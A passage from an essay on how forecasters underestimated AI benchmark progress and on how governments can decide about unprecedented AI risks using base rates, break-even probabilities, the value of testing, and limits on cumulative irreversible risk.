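| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
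| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

All four outcomes depended on how fast large language models improved, so it would be fairer to count the superforecasters' error as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur.

Superforecasters generally start from base rates, and this probably contributed to the underestimates through the choice of which past record to use. The history of AI was full of failed promises. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and anyone who took such predictions as a reference class would have been sceptical in 2022. But scores on language benchmarks had risen quickly for several years as companies trained larger models, and a forecaster who extended that trend would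 have expected more.

Reliance on past rates of change cannot fully explain why forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on the MATH test in June 2022. The best model at the time scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 13 percent, and the result was 50 percent. The test was so new that they had almost no past rate of improvement to rely on. Participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about some climate technologies, which we would not expect if they simply assumed that change would be slow.

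The specialists' better record on AI does not show that their longer-term fears are right. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views about catastrophe. It is also too early to score the long-term forecasts from 2022, in which the median superforecaster gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the median AI specialist gave 12 percent.

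### Deciding without a base rate

When a government has to decide about a danger that has never occurred, the absence of past disasters is some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to think. If 20 generations of a technology have passed without a catastrophe, a risk of up to 14 percent per generation is still compatible with that record at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This calculation also assumes that every generation is equally dangerous, whereas the fear about AI is that later models will be more dangerous.

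Officials can also ask how probable a disaster would have to be to justify a precaution, instead of estimating its probability directly. This break-even probability is *C/L*, the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. As a hypothetical example, suppose slowing AI development would cost $500 billion and could prevent a loss of $10 trillion. The break-even probability is 5 percent if slowing down is certain to work, and 10 percent if it would work only half the time. Officials can then compare this threshold with estimates from several reference classes. If the estimates are all well above or all well below it, they don't need to decide which class is right.

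The rule is much less helpful when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Superforecasters put the probability that a tenth of humanity would die at 2 percent, and AI specialists put it at 12 percent. If they disagreed that much about this loss, one group would reject the precaution and the other would accept it, and the calculation would only make their decisions look more rigorous.

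It may then be better to pay for information first. Suppose the true probability is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and the two seem equally likely. The average is 5.05 percent, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $505 billion, about the same as the $500 billion cost of slowing down. Now suppose a $20 billion testing programme could reveal which probability is right. Half the time, officials would learn that the danger was high and spend the $500 billion. The other half, they would accept the small remaining risk, which has an expected cost of $10 billion. The expected total is 20 + 250 + 5 = $275 billion, more than $200 billion less than either alternative. This works only if the tests can distinguish the two cases and finish before the danger arrives, which is the main argument for a short pause over a long one and for letting outsiders such as METR see more of the evidence.

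Irreversible losses cause a deeper problem because humanity cannot average its own extinction against other outcomes, as an insurer averages losses over thousands of policies. If each new generation of models carried a 1 percent risk of permanent disaster, a government might find every release worthwhile on its own, but the chance of disaster after 50 releases would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Officials who judge each release separately therefore also need a limit on the total risk.

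Treating the loss as infinite does not solve this. Any precaution would then be justified, however small the probability of the loss, and so would its opposite. A person could argue for stopping AI because it might destroy humanity, or for hastening it because it might prevent a pandemic that would. Precautions can also do permanent harm. Patients can die waiting for a delayed treatment, and a government that gains the power to block models may not give it up. An expiry date, like the one Berg and his colleagues in effect gave their moratorium by calling a conference, makes it less likely that the government keeps that power, but it does not help patients who die during the delay.
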